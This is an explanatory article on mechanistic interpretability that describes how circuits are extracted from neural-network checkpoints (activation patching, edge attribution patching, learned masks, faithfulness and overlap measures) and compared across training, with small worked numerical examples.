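# How circuits form in neural networks during training, seen through sub-networks extracted at checkpoints

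## What circuits, checkpoints and capacity limits are

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by trial and correction on examples. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network arrives at its answers by studying its weights and the values they produce. Much of their work concerns circuits, small parts of a network that each carry out one task, such as finding the shortest route between two points or continuing a repeated phrase. Researchers mostly look for circuits in finished networks, but they can also look in checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at successive points in training, to follow a circuit from its first appearance to its final form.

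### A network with four connections

A neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged.

Take a network with one input *x*, two neurons A and B, and one output. The input feeds both neurons and both neurons feed the output, which makes four connections, each with its own weight. Let the two weights on the input side be 1, and call the two on the output side *a* and *b*. Then:

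A = ReLU(*x*), B = ReLU(*x*), output = *a*·A + *b*·B

The network should return *x* when *x* is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose training starts from *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1. For *x* = 3, both neurons hold 3 and the output is 0.9 instead of 3. The training loss measures this error, here as the square of the gap, 2.1² = 4.41. The training procedure calculates how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.01, and with the input weights held fixed for simplicity, *a* and *b* both rise by 0.126 and the loss drops to about 1.81. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. Language models are trained on so much text that researchers usually count their training in steps, which are single updates of the weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's weights, here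 four of them, after a given epoch or step.

A and B always hold the same number, so every update changes *a* and *b* by the same amount and the difference between them stays at 0.1. Training ends at *a* = 0.55 and *b* = 0.45, where the loss is zero. The loss would also be zero at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, or at any other pair that adds up to 1, so the task determines what the network computes but not how many neurons it uses to compute it.

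Modern language models are transformers, which combine neurons of this sort with attention heads. The weight between two neurons is the same for every input, but an attention head computes new mixing proportions for each text. At each position in the text, the head uses weights set in training to score that position and the earlier ones for relevance. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and passes on a mixture of what those positions hold. If three positions hold 3, −2 and 5, and their shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the head passes on 2.7. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how heads and blocks of neurons all add their results to a running total, the residual stream, from which later components read.

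### Features, computation graphs and circuits

A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate quantity, that the network represents. The four-connection network has one feature, the positive part of *x*, while larger networks have many. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes features in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its neurons respond to curves of one orientation, and some in later layers respond to dogs' heads. A feature may also correspond to a weighted combination of several neurons in a layer, which Olah and colleagues call a direction.

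A computation graph represents a network as components joined by the connections that carry their outputs. Researchers choose how large each component is. *MINAR* (He, Jenne et al., 2026) treats every neuron as a component, which gives one of its small networks 18,240 connections, while studies of language models often treat a whole attention head as one component. A circuit is a sub-network of this graph that carries out a particular task. To test a circuit, researchers run it while ablating everything else, which means removing the other components or replacing their values with zero, an average or the value from a different input.

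Suppose now that the small network only has to tell whether *x* is positive, and that any output above zero counts as "yes". If we remove neuron B and its two connections, the remaining route through A gives 1.65 for *x* = 3 and 0 for *x* = −2, so every answer is still correct. The route through A is therefore *sufficient*, meaning that it can do the task without the rest of the network. The route through B is also sufficient, since it gives 1.35 and 0. The full set of four connections is sufficient too, but it is not *minimal*, because two connections are enough. Linking the input to the output takes at least two connections, so this network has two minimal circuits, which share no connections.

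A circuit is *necessary* if removing it destroys performance on the task. Neither route is necessary, because the other still works without it. Cutting both the connection from the input to A and the connection from B to the output destroys performance, because it breaks both routes. That pair of connections is therefore necessary, but it cannot perform the task on its own.

Whether a circuit is sufficient, necessary or minimal depends on the test. If the output must come within 5 per cent of the full network's, each route fails alone and the minimal circuit has four connections. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore define minimality only relative to a stated condition of faithfulness, such as an error below a chosen threshold. Researchers also report the three properties as quantities. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), sufficiency is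 the accuracy of the circuit alone, necessity is the accuracy of the network without it (low if the circuit is necessary), and minimality is the circuit's share of all connections. On the yes-or-no task, the route through A would score 100 per cent for sufficiency, 100 per cent for necessity and 50 per cent for minimality.

"Minimal" is the most ambiguous of the three terms. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) defines a minimal circuit as one that contains only relevant weights, meaning weights that affect the task in at least one ablated version of the network. By that definition, the circuit made of all four connections is minimal, because each connection matters once the other route is removed. A stricter definition, a sufficient circuit with the fewest possible connections, is the useful one for measuring how far a circuit shrinks.

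Finding such a circuit is harder than it sounds. Hadad and colleagues show why with a toy network that has two binary inputs and six components. The output is 1 when an odd number of the components are 1, and it always equals the second input. One component simply copies the second input and suffices alone. But that component plus two copies of the first input also suffices, since the two copies cancel, and this trio fails if any single member goes. A search that removes one component at a time will stop there, at three times the smallest size. (How extraction algorithms cope with this belongs with the methods themselves.)

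Trained networks, like invented examples, can have several sufficient circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then enumerated its sub-networks and found many different ones that made no errors. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied language models and selected 12 neurons for each of a set of two-step questions, one of them a riddle whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate step is "Simba". Overwriting the 12 neurons with their values from the first step alone usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Across three models, the full group changed the preferred answer on 28 questions. For 17 of those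 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. Checking whether a change to some neurons flips an answer is a weaker test than running those neurons with everything else removed, so the evidence for language models is less direct. It still suggests that researchers often lack the evidence to call a circuit "the circuit for this task".

### Capacity and its limits

Capacity is how much a network can represent. Three things limit it.

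Width is the number of neurons in a layer. With a width of one, the small network has no neuron B and only one possible route. A researcher can instead keep both neurons and limit the number of non-zero weights. A limit of two would also allow only one route, but it could run through either neuron, depending on training.

A penalty is a softer limit that adds a term to the training loss. The term grows with the size of the weights, so a weight stays large only if it reduces errors enough to make up for the penalty. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training, is closely related to the L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of their squares. The L1 and L2 penalties have different effects on a pair of neurons that do the same job, though showing this takes some algebra.

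He and colleagues write that limiting capacity, through either the architecture or a penalty, affects the shape of circuits by making the network less likely to represent one feature with several neurons. They cite *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, in support. The four-connection network shows this almost trivially for limits on width and on the number of non-zero weights. For penalties, the claim is about what training tends to do, and it needs checking case by case.

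### Redundancy and polysemantic neurons

Narrow networks also produce polysemantic neurons, which are easy to confuse with redundancy. Redundancy means that several neurons carry the same feature, as A and B do, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Olah and colleagues give the standard example, a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs.

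A narrower network has less room for duplicate neurons, and more of its features must share neurons. According to He and colleagues, as a network grows, polysemantic neurons split into neurons with one meaning each, and further growth leaves room for duplicates.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports many apparently duplicate neurons, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. One possible explanation in the paper is that weight decay favors spreading a computation over several neurons. Another is that the duplicates agree only on common features, while each also responds to its own set of rarer ones. In that case, the same neurons would be both redundant and polysemantic. A polysemantic neuron also doesn't prove that neurons were scarce, since such neurons also arise in models with spare capacity, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural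 Networks* (2026).

### From finished networks to checkpoints

Attempts to interpret the internals of neural networks go back at least to the 1980s. The search for circuits took its present form in 2020, when Olah and colleagues argued that the weights between features in InceptionV1 implement understandable algorithms. They traced, for example, how the network builds a car detector from features that detect windows above and wheels below. They studied a fully trained network and left aside how training had produced its weights.

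In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The network answered the training half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little success on the other half until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to master it. They called this delayed success on unseen data grokking. They also found that weight decay more than halved the amount of training data needed, compared with most of the other adjustments they tried. Because training accuracy was almost perfect for most of the run, researchers had to look inside the network to find what was still changing.

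Researchers have since applied circuit analysis to whole series of checkpoints. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) compares studying a fully trained model to anatomy and studying how a model develops during training to embryology.

When a circuit appears depends on which circuit one looks for. Backward tracing takes the circuit found at the end of training and tests the same connections at earlier checkpoints. Fresh extraction instead searches for a sufficient circuit at each checkpoint. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) also searches anew at each checkpoint, looking for the attention heads that continue repeated sequences, but it selects heads by their behaviour rather than by a test of sufficiency. The group present when the ability forms overlaps the final group by only about a third, so tracing the final heads backwards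 would miss most of the early ones.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) finds that, in the Pythia family of language models, the set of neurons with most of the effect on a grammatical task generally shrinks over training, though by one measure it grows again at the last checkpoint of one model. The set may shrink because a penalty removes duplicate neurons, or because the network has switched to a method that needs fewer neurons. The neuron count looks much the same in both cases.

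Checkpoints show the order of events during training, but order alone doesn't establish cause. If a circuit shrinks during the same epochs in which a penalty is pushing the weights down, the penalty is an obvious candidate for the cause, but the two could also share a cause or merely coincide. Testing this requires training the network again with the penalty changed and checking whether the circuit still shrinks.

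## Extracting a sub-network from one checkpoint and testing that it suffices

A checkpoint's weights are fixed, so researchers can extract a circuit from it as they would from a finished network. They choose a task, build pairs of inputs for it, score every connection, assemble the high-scoring connections into a circuit and test whether that circuit suffices for the task.

### The task and its paired inputs

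Researchers ablate a connection by replacing the value it carries, and most current methods take the replacement from a second input. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) studied GPT-2 small on tasks including subject-verb agreement. The clean input is "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the corrupted input is "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". They measure performance as the probability of verbs that agree with the clean subject minus the probability of verbs that don't. The loss *L* is the negative of this difference.

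The two sentences differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. A connection that carries only the prediction that a verb comes next has much the same value on both inputs, so replacing one value with the other has little effect. The choice of sentence pair therefore determines what counts as part of the task.

He and colleagues work with networks that take graphs as input. A graph is a set of points joined by links of given lengths. When the task is to find shortest distances from a starting point, the clean input marks the start with 0 and every other point with 1,000. The corrupted input swaps these marks and sets all lengths to zero, but it keeps the same points and links, so every value in the clean run has a counterpart in the corrupted run.

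### Scoring the connections

The most direct score comes from activation patching. Let *z* be the value that a connection delivers on the clean input (the sending neuron's value times the weight), and let *z′* be the value it delivers on the corrupted input. Researchers run the network on the clean input, overwrite *z* with *z′* on this one connection, and record the change in loss:

score = *L*(clean run with *z′* on this connection) − *L*(clean run)

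This takes one forward pass (a single run of the network from input to output) for each connection and each pair of inputs. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and blocks of neurons, so testing them all on 1,000 pairs would take more than 32 million passes.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these separate experiments with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, multiply the change in the delivered value by the slope of the loss:

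score ≈ (*z′* − *z*) · *g*

Here *g* is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when the input to the receiving component changes slightly. A single backward pass, which training also uses to adjust weights, computes this gradient for all components at once. EAP therefore needs two forward passes (one clean, one corrupted) and one backward pass per pair, however many connections there are, or 3,000 passes for the 1,000 pairs.

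The estimate treats the loss as a straight line, so it can be badly wrong where the loss bends. After training, the four-connection network has *a* = 0.55 and *b* = 0.45. If the clean input is −2, the corrupted input is 3, and *L* is simply the output, then activation patching on the connection from the input to A gives neuron A a 3 instead of a −2, and the output rises from 0 to 1.65. EAP gives the same connection a score of zero. Neuron A is saturated at −2, meaning that the ReLU holds it at zero and a slight change in its input has no effect, so the gradient is zero. With the two inputs exchanged, the gradient is 0.55 and EAP gives −5 × 0.55 = −2.75, while the true change is −1.65. Both *Beyond Patching* (2026) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identify near-zero gradients at the clean input as a weakness of EAP.

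Hanna and colleagues' remedy is EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over *m* inputs on the straight line between the corrupted input *x′* and the clean input *x*:

score ≈ (*z′* − *z*) · (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₘ) / *m*, with *g*ₖ measured at *x′* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x′*)

In the example with *m* = 5, the five inputs are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. The gradient is 0.55 at 2 and 1 and zero at the others, so the average is 0.22 and the score is 5 × 0.22 = 1.1. With more steps, the score approaches the true value of 1.65. The method takes about *m* times as much compute as EAP. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough for GPT-2 small, while He and colleagues use 20.

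EAP also fails completely with one popular loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original ones. That divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has been altered, so its gradient at the clean input is zero for every connection. EAP-IG avoids the problem by also measuring gradients at blended inputs.

On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relationship between EAP scores and the activation patching effects they estimate (R² = 0.27, where 1 would mean a perfect linear fit). Even so, on two of three tasks, EAP was better than the leading search method at recovering circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Hanna and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between EAP-IG and activation patching on all six of their tasks, and lower correlations for EAP. The estimates don't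 need to be accurate for every connection, since most connections are irrelevant and only the ranking near the top affects the circuit.

In a graph network the same neurons operate at every point of the graph, so each connection receives one score per point. He and colleagues average these scores over the points and then over the graphs, and take the absolute value last. A connection that raises the loss on half the graphs and lowers it equally on the rest would therefore score zero. They also tried two simpler scores, the weight itself and the gradient of the loss with respect to it. On a network trained on seven graph tasks, the gradient often beat both EAP and EAP-IG. The weight alone did worse on most tasks, and it can't distinguish between tasks because it is the same for all of them.

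### From scores to a connected circuit

The obvious next step is to keep the connections with the highest scores, but these may not join up. Consider a network in which the input feeds neurons P and Q, both of these feed neurons R and S, and R and S feed the output. Suppose the eight connections have these scores:

| Connection | Score |
|---|---|
| P → R | 9 |
| S → output | 8 |
| input → Q | 7 |
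| R → output | 5 |
| P → S | 4 |
| Q → R | 3 |
| input → P | 2 |
| Q → S | 1 |

The top three connections are P → R, S → output and input → Q. No two of them join up, so no signal can travel from the input to the output. If we discard every neuron that lacks an incoming or outgoing connection, we discard all four neurons.

He and colleagues avoid this by adding whole paths. Their algorithm takes the highest-scoring connection that is not yet in the circuit, finds the path from input to output through it with the largest total score, and adds that path. It repeats this until it has added *K* paths. In the example, it starts with P → R, which lies only on the path input → P → R → output, so it adds that path. It then takes S → output, which lies on two paths. The one through P totals 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 and the one through Q totals 7 + 1 + 8 = 16, so the algorithm adds the path through Q. With *K*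 = 2, the circuit has two complete paths, made up of six connections.

Finding the best path takes little compute because information in the computation graph only flows forwards. The algorithm can work through the neurons in order, storing the best total from the input to each one, and do the same backwards from the output. The best path through a connection then combines the best route to its start with the best route from its end. The time needed to find each path grows in proportion to the number of neurons and connections.

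Hanna and colleagues build circuits backwards from the output. At each step they add the highest-scoring connection that leads into a component already in the circuit. In the example, the first three steps add S → output, R → output and P → R, which still don't reach the input. A route first reaches the input at the sixth step, and pruning then leaves only input → Q → R → output. The same problem arose in GPT-2 small on the agreement task, where circuits built from EAP scores vanished entirely after pruning at target sizes of 100 and 200 connections. EAP had scored the connection from the input to the first block of neurons too low, and the circuit needed that connection. A path-based algorithm would have guaranteed a connected circuit, but one built on poor scores can still fail the task.

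### How many connections to keep

Researchers usually build circuits of several sizes and keep the smallest one that passes a threshold. According to Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, the threshold is usually at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance on examples held back from the search. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 85 per cent of full performance using 1 to 2 per cent of the model's connections.

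These percentages come from a normalised score. If the full model scores *b* on clean inputs and *b′* on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores *c*, then:

faithfulness = (*c* − *b′*) / (*b* − *b′*)

One much-studied task is to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John sat down for lunch, John passed the bread to". The measure is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.80 on clean inputs and 0.03 on corrupted ones, so a circuit that averages 3.00 has a faithfulness of 0.79. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit omits components that lower the logit difference, or fall below 0 if it keeps components that push the model towards the wrong answer.

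The smallest circuit that passes may not be strictly minimal, because the search only tries circuits along one ranking. In the toy network of Hadad and colleagues from the previous section, two copies of the first input cancel each other out. Paired inputs that differ in both values give each copy the same score as the one component that suffices, because changing any single component flips the output. Pairs that differ only in the second value give the copies a score of zero. Well-chosen pairs can therefore avoid some of the cases where a one-at-a-time search gets stuck, but they don't guarantee a minimal circuit. For the shortest-path network, He and colleagues had a better check, because an earlier mathematical result gave the size of the smallest possible circuit.

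### Testing sufficiency and necessity

For tasks with discrete answers, sufficiency is measured by *S*, the share of answers that stay the same when only the circuit runs, and necessity by *N*, the share that change when the circuit is removed. He et al. combine the two with a harmonic mean, 2*SN*/(*S* + *N*), which is low if either is low. A circuit with *S* = 0.95 and *N* = 0.10 scores only 0.18, as one would expect when another part of the network can do the same job.

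Sufficiency means different things in different papers. He et al. run the circuit alone, without the other connections. Hanna et al. keep the rest of the model running but feed it corrupted values. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, the researchers run the whole model on one sentence and overwrite only the candidate neurons with their values from the paired sentence. If the model's preference moves all the way from "is" to "are", the neurons score 100 per cent.

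These tests can disagree even on a tiny network. Let the output be A + C, where A = ReLU(*x*) and C is a neuron that always outputs 10. The full network gives 13 for *x* = 3 and 10 for *x* = −2. The table compares two candidate circuits. A circuit passes if it produces 13.

| Test | A → output only | input → A → output |
|---|---|---|
| Run on 3, remove everything else | 0 | 3 |
| Run on 3, give everything else its values from −2 | 10 | 13 |
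| Run on −2, copy in the circuit's values from 3 | 13 | 13 |

Removing everything else also removes the constant 10, so both candidates fail. Filling in corrupted values preserves the constant, and the full path through A passes. With the swap, even the single connection from A to the output passes, because the rest of the network has already calculated A's value for *x* = 3 before the researcher copies it. A successful swap therefore shows that the chosen components carry the difference between the two inputs in a form the rest of the network can use, but not that they can calculate that difference or complete the task by themselves.

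*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* gives a practical reason for swapping: it is hard to define "everything else" when the candidate is a single component. The paper tests necessity separately, by replacing the candidates' values with their averages. It measures circuit size as the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that reaches 50 per cent on both tests. This helps show where information about grammatical number sits, but the count isn't comparable with the number of connections in a circuit that must run alone.

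### Learned masks

The main alternative to scoring is to learn which connections to keep. Researchers freeze the network's weights and give each connection an adjustable gate *q* between 0 and 1. The connection then delivers *q*·*z* + (1 − *q*)·*z′*, so an open gate passes on the clean value and a closed gate the corrupted one. (Some versions use zero in place of *z′*.) Training adjusts the gates to minimise:

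difference from the full network's output + λ · (sum of all gates)

The number λ sets the price of keeping a connection open. At the end, the open gates form the circuit.

Gates left at intermediate values such as 0.4 don't define a circuit, and two common methods prevent this. Continuous sparsification sets *q* = σ(β*s*), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and training adjusts *s*. When *s* = 0.5, the gate is 0.62 at β = 1 but more than 0.9999 at β = 20, so raising β during training forces each gate open or shut. Edge pruning instead draws the gates at random from a distribution that often yields exactly 0 or exactly 1, and training adjusts the probabilities of these values.

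Masks have an advantage when one component backs up another, because mask training evaluates connections together instead of one at a time. Suppose the output is the larger of A and B, and both are 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the corrupted value into either one alone leaves the output at 3, because the other is still 3, so activation patching scores both at zero. Mask training can close the gate on one of them without changing the output, but then it has to keep the other open.

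However, mask training needs many forward and backward passes and must be repeated for each checkpoint. The result depends on λ and, where two routes are equally good, on the gates' starting values. Because mask training fits the gates to the task, it can also find a sub-network that solves the task in a way the full network does not. Testing on new examples can catch gates that suit only the training examples, but it does not show whether the sub-network solves the task the way the full network does.

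### How much the result depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then retested a known GPT-2 circuit for the Mary-and-John task, whose discoverers had reported that it recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. They varied whether they ablated components or connections, whether they replaced activations with averages or with values from another input, and whether they ablated at every word or only where the circuit's description called for it. Some combinations gave faithfulness scores above 100 per cent and others below zero. The version that best matched the discoverers' hypothesis had a median well above 100 per cent.

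Part of this variation reflects real differences in what the tests measure. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that they compiled from a known program, so they knew its correct circuit. One of its connections carries only information about each character's position. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, since positions are the same in both, but replacing it with zero destroys the information. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only when the ablation uses zero. Three search methods, one of them based on learned masks, had appeared to make mistakes on this network and a similar one. All three found the correct circuits once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and for the answer key.

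Scores for single examples are even less stable. Miller and colleagues found prompts on which the circuit recovered tens of thousands of per cent of the logit difference, and they regard such variation as a defect in the proposed circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that it is mostly harmless. Faithfulness is a ratio, and the extreme values come mainly from examples on which the full model barely distinguishes the clean input from the corrupted one, which makes the denominator close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tends to be small on those examples. At early checkpoints the model may not yet distinguish the two inputs at all, so a faithfulness of 300 per cent or −300 per cent may reflect little more than a tiny denominator.

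The extracted connections also vary with the data sample. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) used EAP-IG to extract circuits from GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks. For each model and task, they resampled the data with replacement 100 times and repeated the extraction on each sample. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The mean was 0.561, which for two circuits of 100 connections each means about 72 in common. They tentatively suggest 0.8, or about 89 in common, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

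Changing the settings made the circuits vary more. On a task about completing year ranges, in the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, one variant of EAP-IG gave a circuit with an overlap index of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit. These circuits had between 10 and 33 connections, so a few borderline choices can change the index a lot. On the Mary-and-John task, the same model's circuits disagreed with the full model on about 70 to 80 per cent of inputs, and instability among circuits that fail the task reveals little about those that pass. The year-range result is harder to dismiss, because most of those circuits disagreed with the model on only about 20 per cent of inputs.

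Gradient estimates cause only part of the instability. Méloux and colleagues also calculated activation patching exactly for GPT-2 small, and a typical connection's effect still varied between inputs by about half its average. With EAP, the variation often exceeded the average. Wu and colleagues improve the estimates with a method called CEAP. EAP-IG gives equal weight to every step between the two inputs, although a component's value may change much more in some steps than in others. CEAP weights each gradient by the actual change in that step. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models, CEAP circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG circuits, and often more.

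Wording is a more fundamental problem, because the extracted circuit can depend on the sentence template. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences on the agreement task in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. Méloux and colleagues had found circuits to be more stable under paraphrasing, with a mean overlap of 0.799, but they averaged scores over whole datasets before extracting a circuit, which can hide such groups.

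High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit works by one mechanism. Rai and colleagues extracted one circuit from Llama-3.1-8B for an equal mix of two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as high as that of circuits extracted for each task alone. Yet the circuit extracted for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the one for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28 per cent appeared in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent only in the box circuit. Rai and colleagues also compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and with three. Both circuits worked on each other's examples in only 43 of 136 pairs, and in another 86 pairs only one of them did.

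A circuit can also overlap heavily with a known one without being faithful. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90 per cent of the components in the hand-found Mary-and-John circuit, and its faithfulness was zero. A circuit with nearly all the right components can still fail because it lacks a few crucial connections, so faithfulness has to be tested directly.

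More data would reduce sampling noise, but it wouldn't settle which circuit is right when several suffice. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible sub-network in the "exclusive or" example described earlier, so the many error-free ones they found weren't a product of chance. Two extractions from the same checkpoint can therefore return different circuits that both pass. Even a single one of those error-free circuits allowed several consistent interpretations of what its neurons calculate.

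## Comparing the extracted circuits of different checkpoints

Once researchers can extract a circuit from one checkpoint, they can study how it formed in two ways. They can test the final circuit at earlier checkpoints, called backward tracing, to see when its connections begin to work on their own. They can also search for a circuit anew at each checkpoint, called fresh extraction, to see when any sufficient circuit exists and how small it is. The two methods can give very different dates for when a circuit formed in the same training run.

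### Two dates for one circuit

The four-connection network from earlier has an output of *a*·A + *b*·B. Suppose that training continues after the loss reaches zero and gradually changes the network until neuron A produces all of the output. The full network returns 3 for *x* = 3 throughout, and a circuit passes if its output is within 5 per cent of that.

| Epoch | *a* | *b* | Route through A alone | Smallest sufficient circuit |
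|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.65 (fails) | 4 connections |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.40 (fails) | 4 connections |
| 300 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 2.91 (passes) | 2 connections |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 (passes) | 2 connections |

The final circuit is the route through A, and backward tracing dates it to epoch 300. Fresh extraction finds a sufficient circuit at epoch 100. The dates differ because backward tracing leaves out neurons that training later dropped, such as B, which supplied up to 45 per cent of the output between those epochs. Someone who had only the epoch 300 date might conclude that the network solved the task for 200 epochs without a circuit.

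He and colleagues' shortest-path network performs well on new graphs by about epoch 1,000, and a search at that checkpoint finds a sufficient circuit. But the connections in the final circuit don't work alone until about epoch 3,000.

Backward tracing can also give a date before the network itself succeeds, because the final connections may already work alone while other parts of the network still spoil the answer. (Researchers who study grokking use a related measure, restricted loss, which is the loss when only the general solution may contribute.)

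Extracting a new circuit at each checkpoint is informative only if the circuit is below some size, because the whole network counts as a sufficient circuit if it can do the task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extracted circuits from Pythia models at each of their 154 public checkpoints, starting each search with circuits containing at most 5 per cent of the model's connections. A failed search doesn't prove that no small circuit exists, since the scores used to select connections may have ranked that circuit's connections too low.

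Extracting a new circuit at each checkpoint can also suggest a large change when the network has barely changed. Suppose the network only has to tell whether *x* is positive, so either route suffices. Between two checkpoints, *a* moves from 0.51 to 0.49 and *b* from 0.49 to 0.51. A search that follows the higher score picks the route through A at the first checkpoint and the route through B at the second, and the two routes share no connections. Researchers can catch this by running each circuit at the other checkpoint. In this example, both circuits would pass at both checkpoints.

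### Size, recall and overlap

Circuit sizes are comparable only if every circuit meets the same standard of sufficiency. Tigges and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that reaches 80 per cent of the whole model's performance at the same checkpoint. If the model's logit difference is 0.5 early in training and 4.0 at the end, the early circuit needs to reach only 0.4, while the final one needs 3.2. An early circuit can therefore meet the standard and still do the task badly, and Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from checkpoints with poor performance generally mean little. Another group, He and colleagues, judges each circuit by its error on the task itself.

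Two circuits of equal size may have nothing in common, so researchers also compare their contents. One useful measure is recall:

recall of the final circuit = components in both circuits / components in the final circuit

Another is Jaccard overlap, the same index that researchers use to compare repeated extractions from one checkpoint.

Suppose the early circuit has components A, B, D, E and F, and the final one has A, B and C. The circuits share two of the six components, so recall is 2/3 and Jaccard overlap is 2/6, or 1/3. The early circuit already contained most of the final one, but three of its five components later dropped out. A study that reports only one of these facts can mislead readers.

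Jaccard overlap is also low whenever the circuits differ greatly in size. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, the 50 per cent standard selects 555 neurons in pythia-1b at step 2,000 and 83 at step 5,000. Seventy of the 83 were already in the earlier set, a recall of 84 per cent. The Jaccard overlap is 0.12, but with sets of these sizes it could not have exceeded 0.15. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 131,072 candidate neurons, would share fewer than one neuron on average.

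Recall has the opposite weakness, because it is always 100 per cent if the early circuit is the whole network. The same researchers use a third measure, which divides the number of shared neurons by the size of the smaller set. In one training run of pythia-410m, the set grew from 23 neurons at step 50,000 to 48 at step 143,000 and kept all of the original 23. The third measure is therefore 100 per cent, although 25 of the final 48 neurons were new.

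The measured overlap also depends on the unit we compare. Tigges and colleagues compare sets of attention heads and blocks of neurons, but two circuits can have the same components but different connections between them. Suppose that in both circuits the input feeds neurons P and Q, and neurons R and S feed the output. One circuit links P to R and Q to S, while the other links P to S and Q to R. Their Jaccard overlap is 1 if we count neurons and 0.5 if we count connections.

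### What has to stay fixed

A difference between two circuits reflects training only if both were extracted in the same way. The inputs must be the same, because a model can use almost separate circuits for different sentence templates, as Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. A change in the mix of templates could easily look like a reorganisation of the network.

Researchers have to use the same ablation method at every checkpoint. In zero ablation the replacement value is always zero, but averages and corrupted values come from the network itself, so researchers have to recompute them with each checkpoint's weights.

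The choice of threshold can reverse a trend. In pythia-1b, the set of neurons shrinks from 41 to 31 between steps 50,000 and 143,000 under the 50 per cent threshold, but under a 70 per cent threshold it grows again at step 143,000. The sizes are also estimates, because the researchers tested only sets whose sizes were powers of two and interpolated between them, so a difference of a few neurons means little.

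Even with every setting fixed, the scores may be less accurate at some checkpoints than at others. If they were worse early in training, the search would need more neurons to reach the threshold, and the circuit would seem to shrink only because the scores improved. The researchers checked this in pythia-1b by calculating the scores with a second method. They started from the attention heads alone and measured how much of the gain from adding 1,024 neurons came from the top 16. On the sufficiency test, the share was 18 per cent at step 2,000 and 65 per cent at step 143,000 with the first method, and 16 and 66 per cent with the second. The shrinkage is therefore unlikely to come from one particular formula, but both methods rely on gradients and could share a weakness.

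### Gaps between checkpoints

Checkpoints can only show that a change happened between two saved steps. The Pythia models have checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens (words or word fragments), so most gaps span about 2.1 billion tokens. If two circuits are both absent at step 1,000 and both present at step 2,000, the checkpoints don't show which formed first, or whether either formed suddenly or over the full thousand steps. A circuit could also form and disappear between two checkpoints without being present in either.

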